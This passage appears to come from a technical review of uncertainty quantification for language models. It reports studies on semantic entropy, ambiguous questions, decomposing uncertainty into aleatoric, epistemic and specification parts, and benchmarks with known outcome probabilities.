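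One study tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, one model at a time. It scored each measure by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if discarding the most uncertain answers first removes the errors in the best possible order, and 0 if the order is no better than random. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer and 0.43 on those with several. The scores of all 16 measures fell, by between 0.13 and 0.35. The largest drop, from 0.61 to 0.26, was for asking the model how confident it was. When any valid answer counts as right, uncertainty still helps predict errors on questions with several right answers, but clearly less well than on questions with one.

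Staliūnaitė and colleagues found the same pattern on existing datasets. They used AmbigQA, TriviaQA and NCQA, a small set of yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" Their six measures also come from one model at a time:

- the highest probability of any sampled answer
- semantic entropy
- semantic energy, which replaces probabilities with the model's raw scores
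- SAR and CoCoA, which both combine probabilities with the similarity between answers
- iterative prompting, which tests whether a model's answers change once it has seen earlier ones.

For Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.54 on the unambiguous questions in AmbigQA and 0.30 on the ambiguous ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.68 and 0.46.

They then modelled ambiguity separately, using a classifier to estimate the probability that a question is ambiguous. Two predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones, estimated the chance of an error, and the system weighted their estimates by the classifier's probability. Another version used the dataset's own ambiguity label to choose the predictor. The table shows the prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B.

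| Measure and dataset | Ambiguity ignored | Estimated ambiguity | Dataset's ambiguity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic energy, AmbigQA | 0.392 | 0.520 | 0.460 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| All six measures, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |

Two of the single measures gained more than 10 points (0.10), but all six together gained only about 2. It is also odd that an estimate of ambiguity should help a single measure more than the label it was trained to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. But the estimate also raised semantic entropy's score from 0.538 to 0.594 on the unambiguous AmbigQA questions alone, where there was no ambiguity to correct for. It must therefore contain other information about errors, which would help explain its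 larger gains. The smaller gains with the dataset's label, 5 and 7 points on AmbigQA, are a safer guide to how much knowing about ambiguity helps.

The much larger gains on NCQA mean little, because the graders accept both "yes" and "no" for its ambiguous questions. Every answer to those questions counts as right, so knowing that a question is ambiguous is enough to know the grade.

Uncertainty scores are poor at identifying ambiguous questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, each of the six measures separated ambiguous from unambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of about 0.54. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.71 to 0.73. The model therefore processes the two kinds of question differently, but this hardly shows in how much its answers vary.

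One earlier result seems to conflict with these findings. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that entropy and consistency remained good measures of a model's uncertainty in the original MAQA study. But as Tomov and colleagues point out, models in that study were asked to give all the valid answers at once. A model that consistently lists heat, fuel and oxygen may seem unsure when asked for just one of them. Asking for the full list could be an easy way to remove some harmless disagreement.

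### Does the disagreement term measure ignorance?

Many researchers assume that average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement term measures epistemic uncertainty. If that were true, the two terms would separate the rock question from the insulin question. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the usual argument for this interpretation. If we knew which model was right, we would have no epistemic uncertainty, so the entropy of that model's prediction would measure only aleatoric uncertainty. Since we don't know, we average the entropy over all plausible models.

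The argument works if each model has learned how the answers vary. The networks that Weiss and colleagues trained on ambiguous pictures had nearly learned this, and their disagreement term barely distinguished the ambiguous clothing pictures from the others, as the usual interpretation predicts. The two models in the rock example have not learned that there are two answers, so their disagreement term is high even though neither is wrong.

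*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* argues that the disagreement term fails as a measure of epistemic uncertainty even in simple cases. If a learner knows nothing about a coin and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible, all of its uncertainty should be epistemic. But the average entropy is 0.72 bits and the disagreement term is only 0.28 bits. The term reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner left with two models, one certain of "yes" and one certain of "no" (an example from Kirchhof and colleagues), although that learner knows more. The paper concludes that the term measures conflict rather than ignorance. This is a serious objection to using it to measure missing knowledge, but a much weaker one to using it to find items on which models conflict.

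The experiments in the same paper support the same conclusion. In three of four combinations of dataset and method, average entropy fell as the training set grew, although the images were as noisy as before, so some of the supposedly aleatoric uncertainty must have been epistemic. When the researchers lowered the image resolution until accuracy collapsed, the disagreement term usually stayed low, but total entropy gave fairly sensible results. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) takes up their criticism and measures uncertainty for each label separately, though it too says entropy has appealing theoretical properties.

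Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, which may explain some of the high correlation between the two parts. Models have had less chance to learn about these images, so both kinds of uncertainty should rise together. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, while the actual values ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and a measure of how far an image lies from the training data. Low correlation is therefore possible on ImageNet, but they found it between scores designed for different purposes rather than between two parts of the same entropy.

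### Asking what the question means

If the rock question said "in the oceanic crust", the two models might both answer mafic. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, turn this idea into a score. They generate several clarified versions of a question and have every model answer each one. Let *q_{m,z}* be model *m*'s prediction for clarification *z*, *q_m* that model's average over the clarifications, and *q* the average over all the models. Then

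H(*q*) = mean H(*q_{m,z}*) + mean KL(*q_{m,z}* ‖ *q_m*) + mean KL(*q_m* ‖ *q*)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain after clarification. Vashurin and colleagues call the middle term specification uncertainty, because it measures how much a clarification is expected to help. These two terms add up to the average entropy. The last term is the disagreement term, calculated after averaging over clarifications.

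The table applies the formula to two models and two clarifications of the rock question, one about the oceans and one about the continents. All values are in bits.

| Answers to the clarified questions | Remaining uncertainty | Specification uncertainty | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models answer mafic for the oceans and granite for the continents | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One model always answers mafic, the other always granite | 0 | 0 | 1 |
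| Both models divide their probability evenly each time | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1 bit in every row, but each calls for a different action. In the first, it makes sense to ask which crust the user meant. In the second, at least one model needs better knowledge. In the third, neither a clarifying question nor better knowledge would help if the models' probabilities are right, and the system should decline to answer.

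The extra information is a set of guesses about what the user might have meant. Vashurin and colleagues show that these guesses can't be derived from questions and answers alone, because an unclear question and a clear one with a random outcome can produce the same distribution of answers. In their text experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each input. If none of them captures the intended meaning, the score will be wrong.

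The researchers tested the method on four models from different developers. The first two columns show how well each score detects unclear inputs, which are either ambiguous AmbigQA questions or passages from which the researchers had removed a key piece of information. The last two columns show how well each score detects wrong answers when the input is clear. All values are AUROCs.

| Score | Ambiguous questions | Incomplete passages | Errors on clear questions | Errors on complete passages |
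|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement term, original input | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the average, original input | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Specification uncertainty | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

This is the most direct evidence about separately trained language models. The entropy of their average prediction was good at finding errors on clear questions but no better than chance at finding ambiguous questions. Clarifications raised the score for finding ambiguous questions to 0.60, which is still modest, but barely helped with the incomplete passages. Specification uncertainty also predicted errors on clear AmbigQA questions (0.72), so a high value doesn't reliably mean that a question is unclear.

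A reviewer checking a benchmark can also use the clarifications to add the missing detail to the question. AmbigQA already provides a clearer version and an answer for every interpretation of each ambiguous question, according to *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026). That paper's method is meant to identify which part of a question causes the ambiguity, which would help a reviewer decide what to rewrite.

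### Comparing interpretations instead of answers

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that a question's ambiguity can be found without answering it. They ask a language model to list clarified versions of the question, merge those that mean the same thing and calculate the entropy of the interpretations. For "When did the series The Office end?", some versions might specify the British series and others the American one. If the list is split evenly between the two, the entropy is 1 bit, whether or not the model knows either date.

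Nahum and colleagues give two reasons why a model's answers can mislead about whether a question is ambiguous. A model that knows only the American series' date may give it for both series, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also answer two equivalent wordings differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Different interpretations can also share a correct answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Nahum and colleagues still count that question as ambiguous because the difference could matter later in a conversation. The ambiguity is harmless to someone checking an answer key, since the recorded answer is right under both interpretations.

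On three benchmarks, covering text questions, questions about pictures and database queries, their best method had an average AUROC of 0.633 for finding ambiguity, compared with 0.609 for the best method that uses answers. The stronger argument for their method is that it needs 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. It lists possible meanings but doesn't indicate whether an answer is right. It would also miss the fire triangle question, which has only one meaning but three valid answers.

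### Test sets with known probabilities

Human votes and Wikipedia counts only estimate the true distribution of answers. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead invent the world that their questions describe. They write the rules that determine an outcome, hide some of the relevant facts and turn the rest into a short memo. Because they know the rules, they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome given the memo.

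One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow and asks whether it will default on its debts within a year. The true probability is 12.3%, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.54 bits. Under Tomov and colleagues' definition, a model that predicts 12.3% has no epistemic uncertainty, and one that predicts 50% has 0.46 bits. An ordinary dataset would record only whether the company defaulted, which isn't enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

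Dai and colleagues used these probabilities to evaluate 16 models one at a time and did not test disagreement between them, but the same memos would suit that test well. Someone could give them to several models, calculate the disagreement term for each memo and check whether it rises with the distance between the average prediction and the true probability. Even if it did, the rock question would still be open, because the memos' questions are yes-or-no questions with a clear meaning, and their uncertainty comes from hidden facts rather than from a second valid answer.
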